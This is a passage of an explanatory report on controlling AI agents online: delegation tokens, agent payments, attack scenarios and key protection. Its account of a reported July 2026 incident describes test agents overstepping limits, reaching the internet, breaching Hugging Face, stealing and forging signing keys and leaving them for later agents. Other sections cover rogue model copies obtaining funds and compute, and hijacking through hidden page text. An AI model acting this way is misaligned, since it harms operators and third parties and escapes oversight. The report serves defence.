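Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) complains that websites can see an agent but not its user. The post is about agents that run on somebody else's computers. Rijo reports that it names Muse from Meta and dots from OpenAI as examples. The post also sets out the principle that users and sites should keep their normal responsibilities to each other even when an agent stands between them.

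To help sites hold users to those responsibilities, Cloudflare offers the Hashed User ID, the scrambled account identifier mentioned earlier. The feature seems to be the one that Cloudflare had already introduced for detecting account fraud, now applied to agents. It works from the user's login at the site:

1. The user's agent logs in to the shop, with a username for example.
2. Cloudflare, whose network carries the request, turns the username into a string of characters that reveals nothing by itself. The same username gives a different string on another site.
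3. The shop sees the string next to its other information about the traffic, and can write a rule that blocks or challenges that account.

If the criminal's 500 visits all use one shop account, the shop can block that account and still accept the platform's other agents. Shops could already suspend accounts in their own databases, but Cloudflare's account blocking stops the requests before they reach the shop, and it lets staff see one account's activity across many IP addresses and devices. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard for investigating accounts this way, which the company introduced because fraudsters were using AI to get past checks that look at each request separately.

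The identifier is useful only where people log in, because an agent that reads public pages or checks out as a guest has no account for Cloudflare to hash. It also covers only large customers who pay for bot management and switch the feature on, according to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* documentation.

The shop learns that one account made these visits, but not the owner's legal name or what the owner does on other sites. If a criminal opens 50 shop accounts, the shop sees 50 unrelated strings. If the criminal has taken over an honest customer's account, the shop sees that customer's string, and blocking it punishes the victim.

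Cloudflare is also testing a method that doesn't depend on logins. It uses the Forwarded header, an existing web standard, to pass information about an intermediary's end user to the site. The site would have to trust whoever wrote the header.

### Credentials that carry the user's permission

A site may recognise an agent and its user's account without knowing what the user allowed. Many agents log in as their user. The site then can't tell whether the user or the agent is acting, and it has no record of any limits on the agent. If the user disputes an order and blames the agent, the site has no way to check the claim.

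A delegation credential identifies an agent and proves that a user gave it certain powers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes an authorisation that a person creates for one specific agent and that a website can verify. It can list the agent's permissions, identify the particular copy of the agent, and include information about the agent's abilities and known failures, or about the user. It must be cryptographically linked to the digital identity of the person who granted it, for instance through their email account.

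Most current designs build on OAuth. Cloudflare's *Building the agentic cloud* (2026) describes the company's adoption of RFC 9728, an OAuth standard that lets a service publish where agents should request permission. The agent can then act for a particular user. Previously it might have used a service account, a login that belongs to the software and often has broad powers.

### Following one delegation

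Suppose Dana wants Shopbot's agent to bid on lot 412, but to spend no more than $200. The procedure could go like this:

1. The agent asks the auction site where to request permission. The site sends it to its login server.
2. The login server asks Dana to sign in. She types her password there, so Shopbot never sees it.
3. The server shows her the request: Shopbot wants to bid on lot 412, up to $200, until six o'clock on Friday. She approves.
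4. The server gives Shopbot a signed token that records what she approved.
5. The agent sends a bid of $150 with the token attached, and signs the request with Shopbot's key.
6. The site checks the signature and the token, compares the bid with the limit and accepts it.

The contents of the token could look like this, using fields that OAuth and its extensions already define:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.auction.example",
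  "sub": "dana-4471",
  "client_id": "https://shopbot.example",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "bid", "lot": 412, "max": 200, "currency": "USD" }
  ],
  "exp": 1789149600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "k7Qe..." }
}
```

The first three fields name the server that issued the token, Dana's account and the agent's operator. The next two give the limit and the expiry time. The last field holds the fingerprint of Shopbot's public key, which also appeared in the signature headers of Shopbot's earlier request. The site can require the two to match. If it does, someone who steals the token but not the signing key can't use it, whereas an ordinary bearer token would work for the thief.

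If the agent bids $250, the site refuses the bid even though the signature and the token are both genuine. A delegation credential can therefore contain an agent that tries to exceed its limits, if the user set those limits narrowly and the site enforces them. It offers much less protection if Dana approves "full access to your account" because she is tired of reading permission screens.

Limits on total spending are harder to enforce. If Dana allows $200 in all, two winning bids of $150 would each pass if checked separately, so the site has to keep a running total. If she gives the agent the same allowance at a second auction house, neither site has a record of what the agent has spent at the other. Payment networks can track total spending across shops because every payment passes through them.

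The token also proves only that the holder of account dana-4471 agreed. A rogue agent that opens an account in a false name can approve its own request and receive a valid token. The delegation then leads back to no accountable person, and the site depends on the checks it made when the account was opened.

### Passing the permission on

Shopbot's agent might ask a second agent, run by a valuation company, to read the condition report for lot 412. The second agent needs permission to read the report but not to bid. The site should be able to confirm that Dana gave Shopbot permission to read and bid, and that Shopbot passed on only the permission to read.

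OAuth does not guarantee this today. One of its extensions, RFC 8693, lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain, but sites that follow the standard must not use that list to decide on access. They base the decision on the latest token and the agent now using it, and trust the issuer to have applied the earlier limits.

IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a draft from August, is meant to fill this gap. Each handover could only narrow the permission, and the site could check the whole chain, including Dana's conditions, without contacting anyone. In the example, Shopbot could pass on authority to bid only up to $200, so a credential from it that let the valuation agent bid up to $500 would fail. The draft adds these rules to existing credential formats. However, a site that checks offline may keep accepting a permission until it expires, even if Dana has withdrawn it.

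Other proposals give every running agent its own identity. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with that instance could look up its safety certifications, its past incidents or whom to contact to shut it down. Similarly, in an IETF draft by Sharif, two copies of the same agent running at the same time would have different identities, each separate from that of the person or company they serve. A signed "agent passport" would tie each identity to a public key and a trust level.

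An ID for each instance would let a site block one misbehaving session without blocking the others. The draft defines an agent's identity as non-transferable, but an agent that can read its own signing key can copy itself and the key to another machine. The two copies would share one identity, and a site could not tell them apart. A trust level also means little until sites agree on who may assign it.

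Both proposals are IETF drafts, which anyone can submit, and neither is a standard. Web Bot Auth's working group doesn't seem the obvious place for them, because its charter excludes the identity of end users. Cloudflare's coalition on delegation may offer another route, but Rijo reports that Cloudflare has not named its members. If companies instead build their own incompatible systems, websites will have to integrate each one separately, and each will have its own security flaws.

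### The gatekeeper objection

Lists like Cloudflare's give a few companies influence over which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but objects to the programme built on them. To join, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes entries whose traffic stops and restores them when it resumes. The article calls this both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

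The traffic requirement makes it harder for a newly escaped copy of a model to qualify, because the copy has no history of visits. It also shuts out legitimate agents, such as a student's first agent or the consumer group's price-checking bot, which may visit a shop only twice a month.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in which agents are approved. Its own Browser Rendering service was on its signed-agents list from the start, and it decides whether to approve competing platforms. An operator it rejects therefore has reason to want an independent appeal, though this does not show that Cloudflare has treated anyone unfairly.

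Defenders of such lists can reply that a signature alone keeps nobody out, since a blocked agent can move to a new address and sign again. Someone has to track which signers have behaved well, and most small sites lack the staff to do it. Cloudflare's directory is public, and its customers can now set their own policies for AI crawlers and agents. Any site can also verify signatures itself and keep its own list, because operators publish their keys.

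This reply is strongest for large sites. A small shop will probably keep whatever settings its network provider supplies, and if one provider serves much of the web, its default is almost a rule for everyone. More lists would help. An early IETF draft on a registry of signers notes that sites have no reliable way to learn an agent's purpose or whom to contact about it. If operators published these details in a common format, universities, consumer groups or trade bodies could compile lists at little cost.

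Some sites may prefer to charge unknown agents. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August, with identity optional. Letting agents pay without identifying themselves spares small developers the application process, but it also admits any rogue agent with money.

Competing lists carry a similar risk. If a site accepts agents from any of ten lists, a rogue agent only needs to get onto one, and it will look for the list with the weakest checks.

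## How payment networks authorise purchases by agents

Unlike the auction house, a card network can hold Dana's agent to one spending limit across many shops. It sends each payment to the bank that issued Dana's card, which approves or declines it within seconds. The issuing bank therefore checks every purchase an agent makes by card, even after a shop has accepted the agent's signature.

Visa and Mastercard have extended this system to agents. In October 2025 Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, which lets an agent identify itself to a merchant (Visa, 2025). A companion product, Visa Intelligent Commerce, supplies the means of payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay does both. Both networks build their signatures on Web Bot Auth and replace the customer's card number with a network token, a substitute number that the network can limit to one agent, merchant or amount.

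AI agents make few online purchases so far. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months, but its chief executive told investors that agent payments would remain "very small" next to the rest of the business over the following year. In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents handle 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value, which would make the average agent purchase worth about half as much as the average online purchase.

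### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Dana wants Shopbot's agent to buy a used camera lens from a shop called Lensbarn, within seven days and for no more than $200. Her card has $5,000 of unused credit. With Visa, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. Shopbot registers. It gives Visa its legal name, its website and either a tax number or proof of a relationship with a bank that processes card payments. It also adds its public key to Visa's registry of agents. Visa has to approve it at each of three stages, and only the last uses real money.
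2. Dana enrols her card. Visa creates a token but keeps it inactive until she has proved who she is, for instance with a code from her bank. She also sets up a passkey, a signing key on her phone that she unlocks with her fingerprint or face.
3. Dana approves an instruction with her passkey: Lensbarn, up to $200, within seven days. Visa stores it.
4. The agent visits Lensbarn and signs its requests. Lensbarn, or the network in front of it, checks the signatures against the key in Visa's directory. A tag in each signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
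5. The agent finds a lens for $180 and asks Visa for the means to pay $180 to Lensbarn. Visa checks the agent's signature, compares the request with Dana's instruction, and returns the token with a one-time code.
6. The agent enters these at the checkout. Lensbarn's payment processor asks Visa for $180. Visa compares this with the agent's request in step 5, looks up Dana's real card number and passes the payment to her bank.
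7. The bank approves or declines. It might decline because Dana has reported her card stolen, has no credit left, or never normally buys anything like this.

Visa protects Dana by checking the agent's request for credentials against her instruction, and then checking the shop's request for money against the agent's request. The second check is difficult because a shop may trade as Lensbarn online and appear in bank records as "LB Retail 0042", so Visa needs a reliable way to link the two names. If the matching is too strict, legitimate payments fail, but if it is too loose, restricting the agent to one merchant offers little protection.

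The limits also depend on what Dana fills in. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires an instruction to have a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description, but naming a merchant is optional.

Agent Pay follows a similar sequence. At checkout, the agent submits what Mastercard calls a Dynamic Token Verification Code. Fourez (2025) explains in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that this fits the ordinary card fields, so shops can accept it without writing new software. Agents may not use a card that the shop already has on file, even after logging in to the customer's account. According to Mastercard's guide for merchants, *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, this is because the bank could not recognise the purchase as an agent's without an agent token.

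### Who checks what

| Party | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shopbot | That its customer has logged in and approved the purchase | That the customer is using someone else's card |
| Lensbarn, or the network in front of it | That a registered agent signed the request | That the agent has departed from Dana's wishes |
| Visa | The agent's signature, the merchant, the amount and the expiry time | That the agent is buying the wrong item |
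| Issuing bank | Identity at enrolment, then credit and signs of fraud at each payment | That the person who passed the identity check was not Dana |

Registration makes these signatures more informative than ordinary Web Bot Auth signatures. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that Visa and Mastercard each host the key directory for the agents they have registered. A rogue agent can't add its key to Visa's directory without going through Visa's application process.

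However, Visa also allows an intermediary, called an "agent enabler", to handle enrolment and tokens for many smaller agent companies, which then don't hold their own token-requestor IDs. Visa therefore relies partly on how well the enabler knows its customers, much as a website relies on a browser platform that signs for everyone who rents from it.

Merchants also have to implement the signature check correctly. Mastercard tells them to refuse signatures valid for more than eight minutes, but the signature in its guide's example request is valid for an hour. The guide's sample code also accepts Visa's two tags but rejects Mastercard's own, so a shop that copied it unchanged would turn away legitimate Mastercard agents. Merchants should test their checks with real agents from both networks.

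A shop that recognises agents from one network may not recognise those from another. Worldpay, a payment processor, complains that each company issues its own proof of verification, which doesn't carry over to the others. In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies were trying to make their systems work together. Visa is also piloting a single connection for agent payments, which The Paypers says handles other networks' cards as well as its own.

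### Signed proof of what the buyer wanted

The bank can check that a $180 purchase is within Dana's $200 limit, but it can't see that the agent bought a gift card instead of the lens she wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, adds signed records called mandates. In the original design, Dana signs the final basket if she is present at the checkout. If the agent shops without her, she signs her instructions beforehand, such as "a used 50 mm lens, up to $200". Another mandate shows the network and the bank that an agent took part.

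In March 2026, Mastercard released Verifiable Intent, a related system it developed with Google. It links the customer's verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase in a record that is hard to tamper with. Each party receives only the part it needs, so the bank might get proof of the spending limit without the whole conversation. The record accompanies the transaction and should make disputes quicker to settle, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

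Such a record prevents a bad purchase only if someone compares the basket with the instructions before the money moves. Otherwise it mainly helps people decide who bears the loss. It is also less useful when the instructions are vague. If Dana asked for "something nice for my father", a $200 gift card would arguably comply.

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, took a simpler approach with the shared payment token. When a ChatGPT user confirms a purchase, Stripe issues a token limited to one seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the seller charges it without seeing the card number. The token records the limits the buyer agreed to, but not a signed description of the goods. PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began working directly with Visa in June to help developers and merchants accept Visa payments that agents start.

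### What three attackers could take

The token described earlier works only at Lensbarn, for seven days and up to $200 in total. How much an attacker can take depends on where in the process they get in.

A thief who copies the token from Lensbarn's order records can't spend anything with it, because the agent has already used the one-time code that went with it. If the thief copies both the token and the code before the agent pays, they can spend $180 at Lensbarn once, because Visa expects a payment of that amount to that shop. With an ordinary card number, the thief could have spent all $5,000 of Dana's credit at any shop that accepted the card.

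A thief could gain far more by stealing from Shopbot itself. With Shopbot's signing key and the other credentials it uses to connect to Visa, the thief could in principle request payment for every customer who has an open instruction. If 10,000 customers each had $200 outstanding, those payments could total $2 million, although only at the shops those customers had named.

A hijacker can misuse the agent without stealing any credentials. For example, hidden text on a product page could get the agent to buy a $200 Lensbarn gift card and email it to the hijacker. The payment would go through because the agent, the merchant and the amount would all match what Visa expects. If the limit applied to each payment instead of the total, five such orders a day would come to $7,000 over the week, and only Dana's $5,000 credit limit would stop them.

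If Dana had not named a merchant, the hijacker could have sent the agent to a fake shop and collected the money directly. The Green Sheet (2026), a payments trade magazine, argues that the industry invests heavily in verifying agents as buyers but has almost nothing equivalent for sellers. The closest thing is Visa's Agentic Directory, which lists merchants Visa has verified. Agents on Visa's infrastructure will deal only with those merchants. That should keep out many fake shops, but it doesn't prevent a hijacked agent from buying a gift card from a real one.

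The fraudulent enroller steals the most money. This attacker has Dana's card details and has tricked her into revealing the code from her bank. They open a Shopbot account in her name, enrol her card and set up a passkey on their own phone. They then write their own instruction, which allows spending up to $5,000 at any merchant for a month. The limits Dana set make no difference because the attacker never uses her token.

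| Attacker | What they have | Most they could take from Dana's card |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | A token whose one-time code the agent has used | Nothing |
| Thief | A token and an unused code | $180, once, at Lensbarn |
| Hijacker | Influence over Dana's agent | $200, at Lensbarn |
| Fraudulent enroller | Dana's card details and her bank's code | $5,000, at any shop that accepts the token |

### Why the bank's decision makes this gate strong

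The bank decides whether to approve each payment an agent makes, using information that no single shop has, whereas a website may check the agent only when it arrives. If Dana calls her bank at noon, the bank can decline the agent's next payment at 12:01, wherever the agent is shopping, and Lensbarn doesn't have to update anything. The network can also suspend the agent's token without cancelling Dana's card.

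The bank doesn't need to work out whether the agent is rogue either, only whether the payment looks like one Dana would make and falls within her limits. According to Eco, a stablecoin company that publishes explainers on rival payment systems, the bank generally bears the loss from fraud on a validly issued Mastercard token, so it has good reason to judge carefully. Dana can dispute the payment, as with any card purchase. Mastercard reports that American Express goes further and covers cardholders for losses caused by a registered agent's mistakes.

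Payment authorisation is the strongest barrier for an agent that needs to spend money. A copy of a model running on its own has no bank account, so to pay by card it must use somebody else's card or get one through a company that doesn't check applicants well. Even if it succeeds, its spending is limited and every purchase leaves a record.

The safeguards are weaker when it comes to confirming a purchase with Dana herself. In many ordinary online purchases, a system called 3-D Secure lets the bank ask the cardholder to confirm the payment. An agent can't usually complete that step, so Mastercard advises merchants to skip it for agent purchases or to expect it to fail. Dana has already approved the instruction with her passkey, but she may have done so days before the agent chose anything. A newer version of 3-D Secure would let the bank send a prompt to her phone while the agent waits. Prompting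 her for every purchase would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, so banks might do so only for large or unusual purchases.

A hijacker can also keep payments small. Three purchases of $30 at shops Dana already uses may not look suspicious to any bank.

### Stolen cards enrolled as valid tokens

Mobile wallets such as Apple Pay have used network tokens since 2014, and criminals soon found that enrolment was the weak point. In 2015 the payments consultant Cherian Abraham estimated that fraud at some banks accounted for about $6 of every $100 spent through Apple Pay, against about 10 cents for ordinary swiped cards. Criminals had added stolen cards to their own phones without breaking the tokens, and some banks' call centres approved the cards after asking for details that were easy to steal.

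The problem continued after Apple Pay's first year. Visa estimated in 2023 that fraudulent enrolment had cost $450 million worldwide in 2022. In 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs described phishing groups that collected card details on fake websites, then asked victims for the code their bank had just texted them. The code let the criminals add the card to a wallet on a phone they controlled.

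Visa lists several ways for a bank to verify someone who enrols a card for an agent, including a code sent by text or email, a phone call and approval in the bank's app. The bank can also accept the device without any challenge. A criminal can ask the victim for a texted code, as Krebs described. Approval in the app is harder to obtain because the criminal needs access to the victim's banking login or has to persuade the victim to approve the request.

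Mastercard's system may offer more protection where banks handle enrolment. Eco describes customers enrolling an agent inside their bank's app, starting with Citi and US Bank. This would stop a criminal who has only the card details and a texted code. In the version that Mastercard describes to merchants, the customer logs in to the agent platform, which then requests the token. Whether this would stop the same criminal depends on what else the bank asks for.

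A low spending limit on new enrolments would help in either case. Suppose each attempt costs a criminal $10 in stolen data and effort. If a successful enrolment is worth $5,000, the criminal profits if more than 1 in 500 attempts succeeds. If the bank caps new agent tokens at $200 for the first week, and usually catches the fraud in that time, more than 1 in 20 must succeed. The cap would inconvenience few honest customers, since most people probably don't make large purchases when they first use an agent.

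A rogue agent could attempt this kind of fraud without human help, because the work is mostly sending messages, running a fake web page and filling in forms. The bank would see a valid token and a genuine customer's card, so it would have to notice the fraud from the purchases themselves.

Network tokens still seem to reduce fraud overall. Visa said in 2024 that they had prevented $650 million in fraud in the preceding year. That figure and the $450 million estimate both come from Visa, which sells tokens and a service that scores enrolment attempts. The two figures cover different years, and neither is a fraud rate. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have published a fraud rate for agent payments, and Hobart-Williams notes that Visa didn't disclose how many of its 281 billion transactions last year came from agents. Until the networks publish both numbers, outsiders can't tell whether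 agent tokens are safer than mobile wallets were at the same stage.

### Merchants that accept plain card numbers

A rogue agent with stolen card details can avoid enrolling them by opening Lensbarn's website in an ordinary browser and typing the card number into the checkout, as a person would. Lensbarn can't refuse typed card numbers without losing many of its human customers. Mastercard said in 2024 that it aimed to end manual card entry for online purchases in Europe by 2030, so this route will probably stay open for years.

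Mastercard advises shops not to block agents just because they are unregistered. Its example is people who shop with open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which they run themselves and which won't carry a network's credentials. Mastercard says shops should treat these purchases like any other online card payment and check the billing address, the security code and, where possible, 3-D Secure. This is fair to honest customers, but it means agents don't have to register to buy. The bank still decides whether to approve the payment, but without an agent token it has no spending limit from Dana to enforce and may not know that an agent is involved.

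Combining the two routes could also leave a security gap. If a shop sees a valid agent signature and skips 3-D Secure, as Mastercard suggests, a hijacked agent could enter a stolen plain card number, which looks the same as a token in the shop's checkout form. The payment would have neither the limits of a token nor the cardholder's confirmation. A shop can close this gap by skipping 3-D Secure only when its payment processor confirms that the number is an agent token.

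### Payment outside the card networks

Cryptocurrency payments don't involve an issuing bank. Under x402, a protocol for paying over the web, a site answers an agent's request with a price. The agent signs a payment from its own wallet, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency pegged to a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request. If the wallet has enough money, the payment goes through. No bank checks whether the purchase looks normal, and nobody can reverse it later through a card dispute.

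The owner of a crypto wallet can set spending limits in software, but a rogue agent that controls the wallet can remove them. A stablecoin's issuer can often freeze the money at an address, but it first has to learn which address to freeze, and an agent can move its money in minutes.

This route is getting easier for developers to use. Lohe and Allen mention that Cloudflare has added x402 to its toolkit for building agents. The card networks are also moving towards it. Visa and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are working to make Visa's protocol compatible with x402. In June 2026 Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, for rapid and often tiny payments between agents, with Coinbase and another exchange, OKX, among the first partners. These links could bring some of the networks' checks to cryptocurrency payments. They could equally give agents funded with cryptocurrency access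 to more sellers, depending on who checks the wallet's owner.

For now, an agent paying this way can buy only from sellers that accept it. Lensbarn probably doesn't, but some companies that rent out servers do, and a runaway copy would need computing power more than anything else. An agent could also try to buy a prepaid card with cryptocurrency. Visa accepts some prepaid cards for agent payments, so if the card's seller asked few questions and the card qualified, the agent could enrol it and get a valid token. The bank would then have little reason to decline the agent's purchases, because bank checks are mainly designed to catch people spending someone else's money, and this agent would be spending its own.

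## Keeping signing keys from being stolen or forged

Dana's bank can decline a suspicious payment even when the agent's signature is valid, but most websites have no such second check. If a rogue agent gets Shopbot's signing key, every site that trusts Shopbot will accept the rogue agent, because its signatures will be identical to Shopbot's. In July 2026, AI agents stole signing keys from two companies and used them without a person directing each step.

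### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses on public models. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they did. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to the test, and broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate.

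The agents exploited some software flaws, but most of their access came from credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) divides their route through Hugging Face into twelve steps. In ten, the agents read something, often a credential, and in the other two they used what they had read to issue themselves tokens. Delinea sells identity software, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but it based its analysis on the commands Hugging Face published.

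Some of the credentials were already public. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on an improvised message board, where agents in later tests could retrieve them. Agents in an unrelated training run had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May and used them to create a repository.

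Once inside Hugging Face, the agents found a single stored object containing 136 keys. One key let them enrol their own devices in the company's private network. Another belonged to a service that many of Hugging Face's server clusters shared, and it made the agents administrators of two clusters within a second.

They also took a signing key that Hugging Face used for identity tokens, which are similar to the token that recorded Dana's $200 bidding limit. The key let the agents write their own tokens, which Hugging Face's systems accepted. Delinea points out that such tokens are indistinguishable from real ones, so the only remedy is to replace the key, which Hugging Face did.

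Reports differ on what the agents accessed with these forged tokens. Delinea writes that Hugging Face saw the tokens used only to read the agent's own private datasets. OpenAI says a forged token was used to download a 731-megabyte private file from "a user's account". Both could be true if an agent controlled that account.

The agents stole a signing key from OpenAI as well. It belonged to Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's research systems, and the agents used it to forge a token that made them administrators. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different model found the stored key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left all this in a part of the server that anyone on the system could read. The new agents forged another administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

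The agents on 19 July therefore didn't have to steal the key themselves. A stolen key can still be used after the agent that took it is shut down, if that agent left copies for others.

### Requests that failed

Some credentials were of little use to the agents because they granted only narrow permissions. OpenAI describes an agent that obtained temporary credentials for one of Hugging Face's servers. It could read information about that server, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

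Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports from Hugging Face's account that the company's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. That count doesn't show what share of attempts the controls blocked, and the agents still read an object containing 136 keys. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the agents gained write access to source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes to the code, and the company's published packages were intact.

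Narrow rights helped only where they excluded the power to issue new credentials. Another agent also obtained a server's identity, but it could use that identity to request 24-hour tokens for a more privileged program. Operators reviewing what a credential can do should therefore also check whether it can be used to create other credentials, and which ones.

### What the case says about rogue agents

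These agents had an operator and had exceeded the limits it set. Their actions show that current models can find credentials, test them, pass them to other agents and use a stolen signing key correctly. An operator should assume that a rogue agent on its network could do the same.

The case is much weaker evidence of how often agents would try to take credentials. These agents took them to solve the test they had been set. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and had trained the research model behind most of the activity to be persistent. Dubach argues that one unusual evaluation is not an estimate of a base rate, which seems right.

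The published accounts also don't describe an agent stealing a Web Bot Auth key or posing as another company's agent on the open web. But the Hugging Face key was an EdDSA key, the same family as the Ed25519 keys that Cloudflare tells operators to create for Web Bot Auth. The mathematics of the signature didn't protect either company, because the agents never had to attack it.

### How many keys are already exposed

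Leaked credentials like the 14 in the public dataset are common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites figures from GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets. GitGuardian found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. Leaks of secrets for AI services rose by 81%.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Of these, 2,117 were valid. An agent that tried one a second could test all 24,008 in less than seven hours.

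Agents may need so many secrets because of how developers build the agents' tools. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on long-lived keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. Thieves can take these secrets from private machines too. In the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, malicious versions of the Nx programming tool collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers, partly by having the AI tools installed there search for secrets.

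A single company can also expose many agents at once. In early 2026 the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open to the internet. The database held about 1.5 million agents' access tokens, and anyone who copied an agent's token could post as that agent.

These figures mostly concern bearer tokens and API keys. There doesn't seem to be a similar count for the keys operators use to sign agents' web requests. Large operators probably guard those keys better than a hobbyist guards the secrets in a configuration file, but small operators can now sign too, and many will store the key the way they store their other secrets.

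### Defences, from weakest to strongest

An operator has to plan for two kinds of attacker. One has a copy of a credential, perhaps from a leaked file. The other has broken into the machine where the agent runs and can do whatever the agent's software can do.

| Defence | What a thief with a copy can do | What an intruder on the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived secret in a file | Use it from anywhere | Copy it |
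| Short-lived token | Use it until it expires | Collect each new token |
| Token tied to a network | Nothing from outside the network | Use it from the machine |
| Token tied to a key in a file | Nothing without the key | Copy both |
| Token tied to a key in hardware | Nothing | Request signatures |

Operators often keep a secret in a configuration file or an environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts). This is easy, but any flaw that lets an attacker read the program's files or settings also exposes the secret. If the program is an AI agent, it may also be able to read the secret and repeat it in a message or published code.

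**Short-lived tokens.** An operator can give an agent a token that expires in ten minutes and have a separate service replace it, so that a token found in an old log or leaked file no longer works. But an intruder on the agent's machine can obtain new tokens the same way the agent does. The method also fails if an intruder steals the key that signs the tokens, as happened at both companies in July.

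A site can tie a token to a network by accepting it only from the operator's own addresses. This is easy to do and stops most people who find the token elsewhere, but it fails against an intruder who gets inside the network. The agents at Hugging Face used stolen credentials to add an outside machine to the company's private network, which got them past the network restrictions on its source code.

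The site can also tie a token to a signing key by requiring whoever presents the token to prove that they hold the key, as with Dana's bidding token. DPoP, which the IETF's working group considered for Web Bot Auth, is a standard method for this. The protection depends on keeping the token and the key apart, because a thief who finds them in neighboring files will take both.

Many laptops and phones have a security chip that creates a key pair and never releases the private key. A program sends data to the chip, which returns a signature. A thief who copies every file on the machine therefore still doesn't have the key. Cloud companies rent out a similar service for servers.

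This is also the only one of the five defences that stops an agent from taking its identity with it when it copies itself to another machine, because the copy doesn't have the key. The copy could still send requests back to the first machine for signing, but only while it can reach that machine.

### The key stays put, but the intruder can use it

A chip usually can't determine why a program is requesting a signature. If an intruder controls Shopbot's server, they can have the chip sign requests just as Shopbot's own software does. The signatures are valid, so they give the sites that receive them no reason to reject the requests.

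This is still better for Shopbot than having the key stolen. The intruder needs continued access to the server to keep signing, and Shopbot can stop the signing by shutting the server down or blocking its access to the key. Shopbot may also have a record of each signature.

However, an intruder can prepare for being thrown out. The agent's software writes the signing and expiry times into each Web Bot Auth signature, so an intruder can ask the chip to sign requests with future dates. Sites would refuse those requests now but accept them on those dates.

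Suppose the intruder wants to visit 1,000 sites for the next 30 days. Each signature covers only the domain and lasts 24 hours, the longest period that Meunier and Major recommend, so the intruder needs 30 signatures per site, or 30,000 in all. A chip that makes 100 signatures a second would produce them in five minutes. Even if Shopbot then removed the intruder and rebuilt the server, the signatures would still work until Shopbot replaced its key.

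In Web Bot Auth, a nonce doesn't stop an intruder from making signatures in advance, because the agent chooses the nonce and the intruder can do the same. It would help if the site sent the agent a fresh random value to sign, because the intruder couldn't know that value ahead of time. This would add an exchange of messages before the request.

Shopbot can also solve much of the problem itself by putting the key behind a separate signing service. Delinea recommends that programs call such a service and never hold the signing key. The service could run on a different machine, set the time on each signature from its own clock and limit how many signatures each agent gets. It could also refuse to sign for sites that no customer has asked Shopbot to visit. An intruder on the agent's server could then get only the signatures those rules allow. The signing service becomes the most valuable target,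 but it is easier to defend than an agent because it is a small program that doesn't read web pages.

### The Agent Authenticator design

Passkeys, like the one Dana used to approve her purchase, are a good defence against stolen passwords. A passkey works only on the site it was made for, and the browser checks the site so the user doesn't have to. But a passkey normally needs a fingerprint, face or PIN each time, which an agent working alone can't supply.

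Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, adapts passkeys for agents. It treats the agent as untrusted and gives it no keys. A separate program, the authenticator, controls keys in secure hardware, and a second program, the runtime, starts the agent and handles its network connections.

Suppose Dana also writes software. She wants a coding agent to fix bugs in one of her projects for a month, but not to publish a new version without asking her. The design would work as follows:

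1. The code-hosting site sends a one-time value. The authenticator creates a key pair for that site alone and returns the public key, with evidence of how well the hardware protects the secret one.
2. Dana's phone shows her a mandate in plain language: the project, the permitted actions, the end date, and the actions that need her approval. She signs it with her own passkey, and the site stores it with the agent's public key.
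3. When the agent wants to submit a fix, the runtime tells the authenticator which site it is connected to. The agent has no say in this.
4. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the mandate allows it, the authenticator signs the site's name, the action, a fresh value from the site and a counter that goes up each time.
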